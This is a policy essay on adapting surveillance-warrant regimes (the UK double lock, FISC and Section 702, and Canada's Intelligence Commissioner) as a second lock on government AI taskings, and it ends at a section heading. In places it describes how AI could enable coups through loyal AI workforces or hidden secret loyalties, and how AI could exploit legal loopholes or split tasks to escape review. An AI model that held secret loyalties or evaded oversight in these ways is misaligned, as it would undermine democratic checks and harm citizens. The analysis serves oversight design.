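# Double-lock warrants and surveillance courts as models for authorizing government AI actions

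## How the British double lock and the US surveillance court work

In the United Kingdom, a warrant for the most intrusive kinds of surveillance is subject to a "double lock". A minister (or, for some powers, a police chief) decides to issue the warrant, and a senior judge must approve that decision before it takes effect. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) decides whether the government may carry out surveillance for foreign intelligence, mainly inside the country or against Americans. In both countries, the people under surveillance cannot object beforehand because telling them would defeat the purpose, so the judge is usually the only outsider who sees the case before the surveillance begins.

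A second lock is any required consent from a body outside the chain of command of the official who wants to act. The British and American regimes are two working examples with long records. They could serve as models for controlling AI taskings, a newer kind of official act in which an official instructs a government AI system to work on a purpose with given data, tools and powers.

### Where the two regimes came from

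The American court is almost forty years older than the double lock. Congress created it in 1978 by passing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), in response to a Supreme Court decision and a Senate investigation, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and Court of Review, 1978-present*. In the *Keith* case in 1972, the Supreme Court suggested that the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches) might require a judge's warrant for national security investigations. In the mid-1970s, Senator Frank Church's committee, known as the Church Committee, investigated the intelligence agencies and detailed allegations that the executive branch had abused its power to conduct domestic electronic surveillance in the name of national security.

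British ministers issued interception warrants without a judge's approval until the late 2010s. That changed after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents in 2013 about the mass collection of communications by the agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ. Three reviews of British law in 2015 reached different conclusions about who should authorize warrants. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee wanted ministers to keep doing so. David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, wanted judges to take over most of that role. A panel at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, proposed that judges alone should authorize warrants in serious crime cases, and that ministers and judges should share responsibility for national security warrants.

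Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister still decides whether to issue a warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, approves or refuses that decision. The Act also created an Investigatory Powers Commissioner to head the system. The Commissioner's office, IPCO, houses around fifteen Judicial Commissioners. It took over surveillance oversight in September 2017, as the European Court of Human Rights recorded in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. Earlier British watchdogs had audited warrants after they were issued. Computer Weekly described the first Commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, as the first regulator with the power to challenge a warrant at the time of issue.

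The UK government introduced the double lock in stages. At the end of 2018, it brought in the last power, equipment interference (hacking into devices) by police and wider public authorities. The rule then covered every warrant under the Act (IPCO, *Safeguards governing investigatory powers now in effect*, 2018).

### A British interception warrant, step by step

Interception means making the content of a communication available to someone other than its sender or intended recipient, while it is being sent or stored. The UK government's *Interception of communications code of practice* (2025) sets out the rules for agencies. In one of its examples, a British company seems to be exporting goods in breach of sanctions. The investigators do not yet know which employees are responsible, so they want to intercept traffic across the company's whole network.

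They start with an application. Only nine British bodies can make one, among them the three intelligence services, the National Crime Agency, the tax authority and three police forces; foreign authorities can also apply under mutual assistance agreements. The application has to give:

- the legal ground for the warrant and the background to the investigation
- the target, by name or description, and the communications the agency wants
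- the reasons why the intrusion is proportionate, including whether a less intrusive method would do
- the likely effect on the privacy of people who are not targets, which the code calls collateral intrusion

In the sanctions case, the investigators must also justify tapping the whole company when tapping a handful of its staff might be enough. They must present their case in a fair and balanced way and make all reasonable efforts to take account of information that weakens it. More than one official inside the agency should check the application before it goes further.

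The application then goes to a Secretary of State, a senior minister who runs a department such as the Home Office or the Foreign Office. (Scottish Ministers handle some serious crime cases in Scotland.) The minister must decide personally. If the minister is away, a senior official may sign the warrant, but only after the minister has expressly authorized it.

Under Part 2 of the Act, *Lawful interception of communications*, the minister must consider the warrant necessary on one of a few grounds, mainly national security, the prevention or detection of serious crime, and economic well-being where it bears on national security. The Act defines serious crime broadly to include any offence for which an adult with no record could reasonably expect three years in prison, and any offence that involves violence, brings substantial financial gain or is committed by a large number of people with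 a common purpose. The minister must also consider the interception proportionate to its aim and be satisfied with the arrangements for storing, copying and disclosing the material. If the target is a member of Parliament, the Prime Minister must also approve the warrant.

A judge, the Judicial Commissioner, then receives the same application that the minister saw. Under section 23 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality, using the principles that a court applies in judicial review. The Commissioner and the minister also have privacy duties under section 2, which the UK Judiciary's *Overview of Relevant Legislation* (2019) sets out. Both must consider whether less intrusive means are available, how sensitive the information is, the security of telecommunications systems and any other public interest in privacy.

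A Commissioner who finds the papers unclear can ask for more information, and IPCO's *Authorisations* describes this as its judges' normal practice. The agency and the minister's department must both answer. Questions go through the department so that its officials can decide whether the minister should see the new information too. Otherwise, the minister and the Commissioner could base their decisions on different facts.

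If the Commissioner approves, the minister issues the warrant, and the agency can have a copy served on the phone or internet company whose help it needs. If the Commissioner refuses, the minister receives written reasons and can either drop the warrant or ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide. Only the minister who made the decision can ask for this review, not the agency. The Act allows no further appeal if the Investigatory Powers Commissioner refuses, whether on review or as the first Commissioner to consider the warrant. In urgent cases the minister can issue the warrant first, and a Judicial Commissioner must rule on it within three working days.

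The judge's refusal has force because anyone who intentionally intercepts communications in the UK without lawful authority commits a criminal offence that carries up to two years in prison.

An ordinary warrant lasts six months. The minister can renew it for another six during its final 30 days, on an application that assesses how useful the interception has been and explains why it is still necessary. A Judicial Commissioner has to approve each renewal. Some warrants must also be cancelled early. For example, if the sanctions investigators find that only a few employees matter, the company-wide warrant should be cancelled and they should apply for new warrants against those individuals.

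Changes between those dates get less scrutiny. When the company sets up new email addresses, a senior person in the agency can add them to the warrant without asking the minister or the judge. Adding a second company requires a new warrant, approved by both. A "thematic" warrant, which covers a group or several people in one investigation, is looser. The minister, or a senior official acting for the minister, can add a new person to it and only has to notify a Judicial Commissioner. Additions that touch members of Parliament, legally privileged material or journalists' sources do need a Commissioner's approval, except in urgent cases. The second lock therefore covers the original decision and each renewal, but not every target added in between.

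### A FISA application, step by step

Title I of FISA covers electronic surveillance and Title III covers physical searches. Applications under these two titles make up the large majority of the FISC's cases. For example, federal investigators might believe a consultant in Washington is secretly working for a foreign government and want to monitor the consultant's phone and email.

A federal officer prepares the application. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), it must identify or describe the target and include a sworn statement of the facts that lead the officer to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that a foreign power or its agent is using the phone line, account or place in question. The officer must also describe the information sought, state how long the surveillance will last, and propose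 minimization procedures, which limit the collection, retention and sharing of information about people who are not the target, particularly "US persons" (roughly, citizens and permanent residents). The Attorney General, who heads the Department of Justice, must approve the application before the officer submits it.

By its own account, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has one of its eleven judges on duty in Washington each week. All are federal trial judges who serve on the court part time. Except in emergencies, the government must first submit a draft application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. The court's staff withhold the duty judge's name until close of business on the Friday before, when that deadline has passed, so the government cannot time an application to reach a judge it prefers.

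A legal adviser on the court's staff then reviews the draft. The adviser often asks the government for more facts or raises concerns with it, and writes the judge an analysis that points out weaknesses. After reading both documents, the judge may indicate that they will approve the request without a hearing, ask for more information, call a hearing, consider conditions, or signal that they will refuse some or all of the request.

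Proceedings in the US surveillance court are ex parte, meaning that the government is the only party. At a hearing, the judge hears from the Justice Department lawyer who prepared the application and a witness from the agency that wants the surveillance. The judge can appoint an independent expert as a friend of the court, but the court considers this unnecessary for most ordinary applications because they depend on the facts of the particular case.

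By this stage the government has a rough idea of how the judge is likely to rule. It can withdraw or file a final application, often revised to meet the judge's concerns. The judge can grant the application only if there is probable cause to think that the target is a foreign power or works for one, and that the target is using, or is about to use, the phone or account the government wants to monitor. Probable cause, the ordinary American standard for a search warrant, means reasonable factual grounds, well short of proof. "Foreign power" includes foreign governments and international terrorist groups.

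The judge then signs an order, often with separate orders to the phone and internet companies whose help the government needs. The judge may shorten the period or require special reports. A judge who denies a final application explains why in writing, and the government can appeal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, a panel of three judges. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the review court first had reason to meet in 2002, 24 years after Congress created it. When the government wants to keep watching someone, it applies again, and because the judges rotate, a different one often hears the renewal.

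Companies can sometimes challenge surveillance directives in court. In 2007 Yahoo refused to comply with directives under an earlier surveillance programme, and the FISC heard both sides before ruling for the government in 2008. The review court upheld the ruling.

The Attorney General can also authorize some surveillance for up to a year without a court order. To do so, the Attorney General must certify under oath that the surveillance is directed solely at channels that only foreign powers use, or at technical signals from property that they openly control, and that it is not substantially likely to pick up the communications of US persons.

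In 2008 Congress added Section 702 to FISA. Under it, the FISC approves a yearly certification and the government's rules for targeting foreigners abroad, and does not rule on each target. The section lapsed in June 2026, but existing court orders let the agencies continue collection until 17 March 2027 while Congress debates renewal (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

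### Two decision-makers or one court

In Britain, a minister and a judge must both approve each warrant. The minister issues it, and the judge, called a Judicial Commissioner, reviews the minister's reasoning. In the United States, the judge issues the order. The Attorney General must first approve the application, and the judge then decides whether the facts meet a test that Congress wrote into the statute.

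A FISC judge mainly has to find that the target belongs to a defined class, foreign powers and their agents, while the British minister and judge have to consider whether an intrusion is necessary for a lawful purpose and whether that purpose justifies the loss of privacy. An American-style test would work for AI taskings only if a legislature could define the proper targets in advance. A British-style test could apply to almost any intrusive act, but it leaves far more to the judgment of whoever applies it.

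The approvers also belong to different kinds of institution. The FISC is part of the judicial branch, and other federal courts have accepted it as a court under Article III of the Constitution, which establishes the judiciary. Judicial Commissioners are judges by background, but they do not sit as a court. They do this work within IPCO, an oversight body that also inspects how the agencies use their powers, so "second branch" describes them imperfectly. Some of IPCO's work looks more like administration than judging. When the police want communications data (records of who contacted whom and when, without the content), IPCO staff approve or refuse the request on the Commissioner's behalf, and no minister takes part.

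## The argument for requiring a second branch's consent to AI tasking

The warrants described so far mostly let an agency collect something new, such as a suspect's phone calls. But an official can learn just as much by having an AI system analyze records that the government already holds or can buy. The case for a second lock on AI taskings is clearest when an official requests this kind of analysis.

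### The example request

Imagine a country where a month of protests has left cars burned and police officers injured. The interior ministry wants to find the people who organized the violence. An official proposes to have an AI system merge three sets of records that cover most adults in the country:

- tax records, which show people's income, employers and charitable gifts
- travel records, such as border crossings and airline bookings
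- phone location records, which the ministry would buy from commercial data brokers

The system would pick out phones that were near several of the violent protests and match them to names. It would then look for signs of organizing, such as arriving in a city the day before a protest or repeatedly meeting other people on the list. Finally, it would rank everyone by how likely they are to be organizers and write a file on each of the top few hundred. The police could use the files to question people, search their homes or arrest them.

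Some of those people may be dangerous. But a journalist, volunteer medic or peaceful marcher who went to every protest would leave much the same trail. If members of an opposition party organized the peaceful marches, the ministry would also have a map of that party. And the system would have searched the records of millions of people whom nobody suspected of anything.

US agencies already buy Americans' location histories from brokers without a warrant, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026). This data used to be of limited use in bulk because analysts had to look through each record. AI systems can now combine millions of records into an account of where people go, whom they meet and what they believe.

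The argument for a second lock on such requests has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse, delay or report an order, which limits what one official can do.
2. Obedient AI systems would remove that limit, and they could do the work of whole departments.
3. Later lawsuits and elections cannot undo some of the harm.
4. Rules written in advance leave gaps.
5. So some AI taskings should need prior consent from outside the official's chain of command.

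The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe makes most of this argument in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), which concludes that the riskiest government AI systems should need Congress's approval before anyone uses them.

### Do officials really hold a leader back?

Without AI, the ministry would need hundreds of analysts for its search, and any of them could object, work slowly or tell a journalist. O'Keefe points out that soldiers and civil servants have their own values and duty to obey the law, and that they lack many of the president's legal protections. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, he, Alan Rozenshtein and Christoph Winter add that American officials might also resist for practical reasons, since the law protects their jobs if they refuse to break it and a later president could have them prosecuted if they do break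 it.

Some dispute that this resistance is a safeguard. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* endorses President Trump's complaint that the federal bureaucracy is slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire. Staff who can obstruct an illegal order can also obstruct a lawful policy that voters chose. Human officials are also an unreliable safeguard, since they carried out the domestic surveillance that the Church Committee investigated in the 1970s.

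Both complaints show that staff resistance is a crude check on leaders, but neither shows that it would be safe to remove. They also give a reason to prefer a formal approver. A judge who applies a legal test and gives written reasons is easier to hold to account than an analyst who quietly delays the work, and the judge is not entitled to block a policy merely because it is unwise.

### Would AI systems obey?

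O'Keefe calls AI systems "scalable subordinates". Unless the law requires otherwise, a government could have them built to obey completely. They would not fear prosecution, worry about their reputations or have crises of conscience. One bad official can do limited damage, but a single AI system could eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy. O'Keefe points out that the US Senate confirms department heads but not their clerks. If a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, though, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head.

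Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, take the idea to its extreme and ask how a small group could use AI to seize power. Today, a leader who wants to do so needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate. The report describes three ways around this:

- An institution's leader could have an AI workforce that is loyal only to them.
- Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that are hard to detect.
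- A few people could gain exclusive access to capabilities that make a coup possible, such as superhuman skill at developing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or hacking.

This forecast concerns AI that is more broadly capable than humans, and a second lock would address only part of the risk. It would make an AI workforce openly loyal to a leader harder to misuse, because the leader would need an outsider's consent for the gravest orders. But it would do little about a system with secret loyalties, since nobody would submit the secret instructions for approval. Davidson and colleagues also recommend other safeguards, including audits for secret loyalties, wider sharing of the most advanced systems, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A leader bent on a coup might bypass the approver unless staff and suppliers faced punishment for helping or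 the system could not run without a signed approval.

However, developers could build AI systems that refuse illegal orders. *Law-following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks as competently as human experts) to obey human laws. Such a system in government would restore some of the check that human staff now provide. It could also review every step of its work, which no judge could do.

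O'Keefe himself now thinks this would not be enough. The law will always have gaps, clever AI systems will be good at finding them, and using a loophole is legal by definition. In the example request, it may be legal for the ministry to hold the tax and travel records and to buy the location records. If no law forbids merging them, a law-following system would merge them. It might also comply if the ministry told it to look for tax offences only among the people on the list. Each offence it found could be real, but the ministry would still be abusing its power in choosing whom to investigate.

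The government can also ask a supplier to change what its AI system refuses. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A public health agency can have good reasons to ask about dangerous subjects, but a government can also press a supplier that is able to remove refusals to do so for harmful purposes.

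### Could courts and voters put things right afterwards?

Governments do most things without asking a judge first. People harmed by officials can sue afterward, and voters can remove the government at the next election. Prior consent takes time and money, so it needs a special justification.

O'Keefe finds an argument for requiring a second branch's consent in cases where later remedies are weak. He imagines a system that combines data from across the government with purchased data, public camera footage and material from the internet. The system identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and recommends whom to prosecute. It would probably find thousands of unknown crimes. A malicious government could use it against political opponents while ignoring crimes by its allies, and defendants would struggle to get a case dismissed by arguing that prosecutors had singled them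 out.

The people in the ministry's files would be in a similar position. They might never learn why the police came, and they cannot sue over a search they do not know about. A court could order the ministry to delete the files, but officials would remember who was in them. If the arrests came shortly before an election, they could weaken the opposition that voters might otherwise have chosen.

Many mistakes are easier to repair. If an AI system wrongly stops someone's welfare payments, an appeal and back payment may undo most of the harm, although a family could still lose its home in the meantime. The weakness of later remedies is therefore a reason to require consent for some AI taskings, but not all.

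### Could a legislature write better rules instead?

Location data shows how a gap arises. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over location data. The Court did not say whether agencies may buy the same data from a broker, and the agencies decided for themselves that they may. No court has answered the question since, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

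The foundation wants Congress to close the gap by passing the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which members of both parties introduced in March 2026. The bill would require a warrant for location data whether an agency demands it, buys it or receives it as a gift. This approach has clear advantages, since a rule that legislators pass in public is more predictable than an approver's judgment and applies to everyone.

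Such a rule would only partly help with the example request. The ministry already has the tax and travel records, so a rule about acquiring location data would not stop it from merging them. The foundation also notes that companies could still volunteer other kinds of data without a warrant. O'Keefe argues more broadly that building and using a government AI system involves more choices than a legislature can foresee, and that judging one specific system is much easier than writing rules for all of them.

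An approver needs rules, though. If the law gave a judge no test to apply, a second lock would replace the minister's personal discretion with the judge's. The legislature would still have to decide which taskings need consent and what the official must show to get it.

### Could the company that supplies the AI be the check?

Even if all four premises are right, the outside check could come from the company that makes the AI system rather than from another branch of government. The company could refuse, as one did in 2026.

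US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI had made possible.

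On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

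The courts have so far disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public, but noted that the department was free to choose another vendor.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the danger that an overly constrained AI model could shut down during a military operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk under that law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals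 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

Anthropic's refusal did some of what an outside check should do. It made a dispute over military contract terms public, and it came from a company that knew more than any judge about where its model was likely to fail. But the refusal could not stop individual misuses. Lin found that the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it.

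The nearest thing to case-by-case consent came up at a December 2025 meeting. According to Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Michael later cited this "approval role" as one reason for the designation.

A vendor is also easy to replace or punish. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports Henderson's warning that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

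There is also an objection of principle. After Lin's ruling, the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Nobody elected Anthropic, and another company might use the same power to protect its profits. These are good reasons not to rely on vendors, but they have less force against a judge or legislature acting under a public law. AFPI would probably object to a judge's veto over military operations as well, because it wants officials accountable to the president to make decisions about war. The ministry's search for protest organizers, however, is a domestic police matter, where judges already approve searches and wiretaps.

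### Which taskings should need a second lock?

No approver could examine every instruction the government gives to AI systems. According to the Washington Examiner, the US government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI as of April 2026, about half of them in operation or in pilot projects. Each use could involve thousands of separate instructions.

O'Keefe would concentrate on government functions that could threaten the constitutional order and for which later remedies are weak. His candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military at home. But these functions include plenty of harmless work, such as transcribing interviews. Four questions about the tasking itself would narrow the list:

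- **Coercion:** could the results lead directly to arrest, search, prosecution or the use of force?
- **Reach:** would the system examine or affect a large part of the population, including many people whom nobody suspects?
- **Irreversibility:** if a court ruled against the government a year later, would it be too late to repair most of the harm?
- **Political use:** is the tasking aimed at the government's critics or opponents, or likely to single them out?

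One workable rule would require a second lock if the answer is yes to the last question or to any two of the others. Political use should be enough alone because it gives leaders the strongest motive for abuse and can damage the elections that would otherwise remove them. For the example request, the answer to all four questions is yes. In doubtful cases the approver should decide whether the rule applies, since an official in a hurry will be tempted to decide that it does not.

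A harder case is a tax authority that wants an AI system to score every tax return and choose which ones to audit. The reach is enormous, but an audit usually leads to a bill rather than an arrest, and taxpayers can appeal and get their money back. Under this rule, the tasking would not need a second lock. O'Keefe might well agree for a different reason, since he would exempt "narrow" AI systems as unlikely to displace civil servants on a dangerous scale. But if an official told the same system to give extra weight to people who donate to certain campaign groups, the tasking would become political and need consent, however narrow the system was.

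Suppose the interior ministry wants a daily summary of public social media posts about the protests, without any names. This would not need a second lock either. It has wide reach, but it coerces nobody and singles nobody out, and a government has good reasons to know where crowds will gather. However, an official who reads the summary could then ask the system who wrote the angriest posts. That question would need the second branch's consent, but the official could type it into a general-purpose AI system in a few seconds. The exemption is therefore safe only if the system cannot identify who wrote the posts without a new approval.

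## Approving a programme or approving each action

A law that requires a judge to approve some AI tasks must also specify what the judge is approving, which could be a single search of one person's records or a whole system and the rules for using it. Surveillance law has examples of both. An individual order lets an agency watch a particular target. A programmatic authorization approves a category of activity and the rules for it, and the agency's staff decide whom to watch.

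### From one target to a whole category

British and American law also has several forms in between. Roughly from the narrowest to the broadest:

- An individual order, such as one under Title I of FISA, covers one named or described target.
- A British thematic warrant covers a group, and the minister can usually add people to it without a judge's approval.
- A British class warrant covers a type of bulk personal dataset, meaning a set of records mostly about people who are of no interest to the intelligence services. A service can then keep datasets of that type without a separate warrant for each.
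- A British bulk warrant lets an intelligence service collect communications or other data in large volumes without naming targets.
- A yearly certification under Section 702 of FISA covers a whole topic of foreign intelligence, such as terrorism.

The class warrant is the closest British match for the example request, because tax and travel records are mostly about people nobody suspects.

The UK's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* provides a looser procedure for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy, for instance because the information is already public and widely known. The head of an intelligence service can authorize a category of these datasets for 12 months if a Judicial Commissioner approves. Staff can then authorize each dataset in the category without going back to the Commissioner. When reviewing the category, the Commissioner considers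 only the service's conclusion that the datasets meet the privacy test, not whether the service needs them. The ministry could not use this procedure for the example request, since people expect their tax returns and movements to stay private.

### Section 702, step by step

Section 702 is the largest working example of programme approval. The US intelligence agencies explain the process in their guide, *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, adds detail in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026):

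1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence sign certifications, each for a category of foreign intelligence that the agencies want to collect for up to a year. The FISC has approved four topics: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, drug trafficking.
2. They send the court three sets of rules with the certifications. Targeting procedures tell staff how to check that a target is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have relevant information. Minimization procedures protect Americans' information, as they do under Title I, and querying procedures limit how staff search the collected messages.
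3. A FISC judge checks the certifications and rules against FISA and the Fourth Amendment. The judge also reads reports of past violations, so the review covers how the agencies have followed the rules as well as the wording. The court must appoint an outside expert to advise it, and it explains its decision in a written opinion.
4. The government can then order American phone and internet companies to hand over the targets' communications.
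5. Agency staff choose the targets. For each phone number or email address they must write down the facts that justify the choice, and three specially trained analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) review it. No judge does. The Justice Department reviews every choice afterwards.

ODNI estimated that the agencies had 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, up from 268,590 two years earlier. It reported only 606 targets under the parts of FISA that require an individual order based on probable cause. A court of eleven part-time judges could not rule on 349,823 separate applications, so requiring individual orders would have ended most of this surveillance or forced the court to approve it without reading much. The government values the programme highly, and by its own figures more than 60% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the president's main intelligence summary,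 drew on it in 2025.

Two refusals in early 2025 show how differently judges assess the two kinds of application. In January the FISC refused an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique under Title I because the FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places or accounts it wanted to monitor.

In February the court refused the new certification on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's minimization and querying rules did not explicitly include FISA's higher standard for information about Americans. Information about a foreigner counts as foreign intelligence if it relates to a purpose such as preventing an attack, but information about an American must be necessary to that purpose. The government rewrote the rules, and the court approved the certification on 9 April.

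### An approval that outlived its law

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date so that it would have to vote on the programme again every few years. On 17 March 2026 a FISC judge approved another year of collection, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The law was then due to expire on 20 April. Congress extended it, but only to 12 June, when Section 702 and the rest of its title of FISA expired.

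The collection continued because the 2008 law included a transition clause that keeps any order or directive in force until it expires. The agencies can therefore keep collecting until about 17 March 2027, nine months after the repeal. Because the court approved rules rather than a list of people, staff appear able to choose new targets during those months.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the transition clause also preserves the companies' protection from lawsuits, and that the FISC can still hold a company in contempt for disobeying a directive. In 2008, the court ruled that directives under an earlier surveillance law remained binding after that law expired. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, argues that companies have "zero incentive" to stop cooperating, although some commentators expected them to stop once the newer law expired.

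If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a Title I order for each target after March 2027. Many current targets would probably not qualify. A foreign banker who is likely to discuss a government's finances by email could be a target under Section 702, but Title I requires probable cause that the banker is a foreign power or its agent. In June two Republican committee chairmen, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order that would, if necessary, authorize surveillance to fill the gap, which would mean the president was approving the executive branch's own programme.

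By early December 2026 Congress had not renewed the law. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wants to attach renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wants to renew it before his party takes control of Congress in January, because he expects the new Congress to pass "a very different 702".

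Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and privacy groups oppose renewal without major reforms. Many of them want to require agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected messages for an American's communications. Opponents also want a separate vote on renewal. In early December, dozens of House members from both parties asked their leaders to keep it out of must-pass bills, according to Common Dreams' *Lawmakers Warn Against Warrantless Spying Powers Attached to Any Must-Pass Bills* (2026).

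A programme approval also stays in force when new people take over the agencies. Sledge reports that Democratic support for renewal collapsed after President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a loyalist who had worked in mortgage regulation, to lead ODNI temporarily. Those Democrats could refuse to vote for renewal, but the court's approval still had most of a year to run.

There is a case for the transition clause. Without it, a deadlock in Congress could cut off surveillance of a terrorist group overnight. Congress also chose the clause itself, and the FISC keeps its power to supervise the programme. But nine months is a long time to use a power that the legislature has let lapse. A government could also exploit such a clause deliberately, by getting a fresh one-year approval just before a law expired. (The timing in 2026 looks routine, since the court had also approved the previous year's certifications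 in March.)

A law on AI taskings could allow a much shorter wind-down, perhaps the three months used in the British act of 2024. Under that act, when approval for a category of datasets ends, the authorizations that staff have granted within it expire after three months unless staff renew them. The clause covers the end of a judge's approval rather than the repeal of a law, but in either case three months would be enough for an agency to finish urgent work or apply again.

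### Canada's partial approvals

Canada has a second lock designed for broad authorizations. The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge who works part time, reviews a small number each year (14 in 2025). The authorizations concern the Communications Security Establishment, which collects foreign communications and defends computer networks, and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS).

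A minister, or sometimes the director of CSIS, first authorizes the activity in writing and gives reasons. The Commissioner then decides whether the reasons are reasonable, which in Canadian law means justified, transparent and intelligible. The agency cannot start until the Commissioner approves. The Commissioner publishes every decision, with secret details removed, according to the *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026). By contrast, the FISC's approval of March 2026 was still unpublished in early December, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

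The Commissioner can approve part of an authorization. CSIS employees and their informants sometimes have to break the law, for example to keep the trust of a group they have infiltrated. The minister authorizes classes of such acts, and in 2025 the Commissioner approved eight classes and refused a ninth, which was new. Canadian law never permits certain acts, such as causing bodily harm or detaining someone, and the minister had only repeated these limits in the statute's words without explaining how the new class would stay within them. The minister also had not considered how the acts might affect universities, the press or democratic institutions.

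The approval can also cover a shorter period than the agency requested. In 2024 CSIS asked to keep a foreign dataset for five years. The Commissioner allowed one year because CSIS had not provided information about an incident in which it kept data related to Canadians for too long. CSIS supplied the information before the 2025 renewal, which the Commissioner approved.

Datasets about Canadians need two levels of approval. The Commissioner first approves a class of datasets, which lets CSIS collect datasets that it reasonably believes belong to the class. CSIS must then get permission to keep and continue using each one from a Federal Court judge, who looks at the actual data.

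### What a judge would see in the example request

The interior ministry's search for protest organizers could go to a judge at any of four levels.

| What the judge approves | What the judge would see | What the judge would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system | The merged records, the permitted purposes, the staff with access and the test results | The protests, since the ministry might get approval months before anyone burned a car |
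| The tasking | The aim, the three sets of records, the definition of an organizer and the plan for ranking people | The names of the people the system would pick out, and how often it would be wrong |
| Each search | A narrow question, such as which phones were near the town hall on Saturday night | The picture that emerges when the system combines thousands of answers |
| Each arrest | One person's file and any other evidence against them | The millions of people the system searched, and the way it chose this one |

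Approving the system would work much like a Section 702 certification. The ministry could ask to use merged records to "investigate serious crime", and a judge might reasonably agree after seeing good test results and strict access rules. When the protests came, an official would decide that they fitted the category, and the judge would have unknowingly approved a search of an opposition movement.

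Approving each search has the opposite problem. An AI system could break the ministry's instruction into thousands of small steps, most of them harmless on their own. A judge who tried to read them all would slow the work badly and learn little about its purpose. If an official later asks the system about a named person, however, the official has made a new decision about that person, and a judge could sensibly review it.

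If the judge saw only the arrests, the consent would come too late to protect the privacy of everyone else in the records. It would still help the person arrested, because a good judge would ask for evidence that this person organized violence and did not merely attend the protests.

The tasking is the best main unit of approval. At this level the judge knows both the purpose and the method, and can change the plan before the system accesses anyone's records. The judge could ask why the ministry needs tax records, which show people's charitable gifts and therefore often their politics. With a power of partial approval like the Canadian Commissioner's, the judge could remove the tax records, limit the location data to phones near the burning cars, and leave the rest of the plan in place. Arrests and home searches should still need their usual warrants, and the police should have to tell the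 judge that an AI system picked the suspect.

### Would programme approval turn judges into rule-writers?

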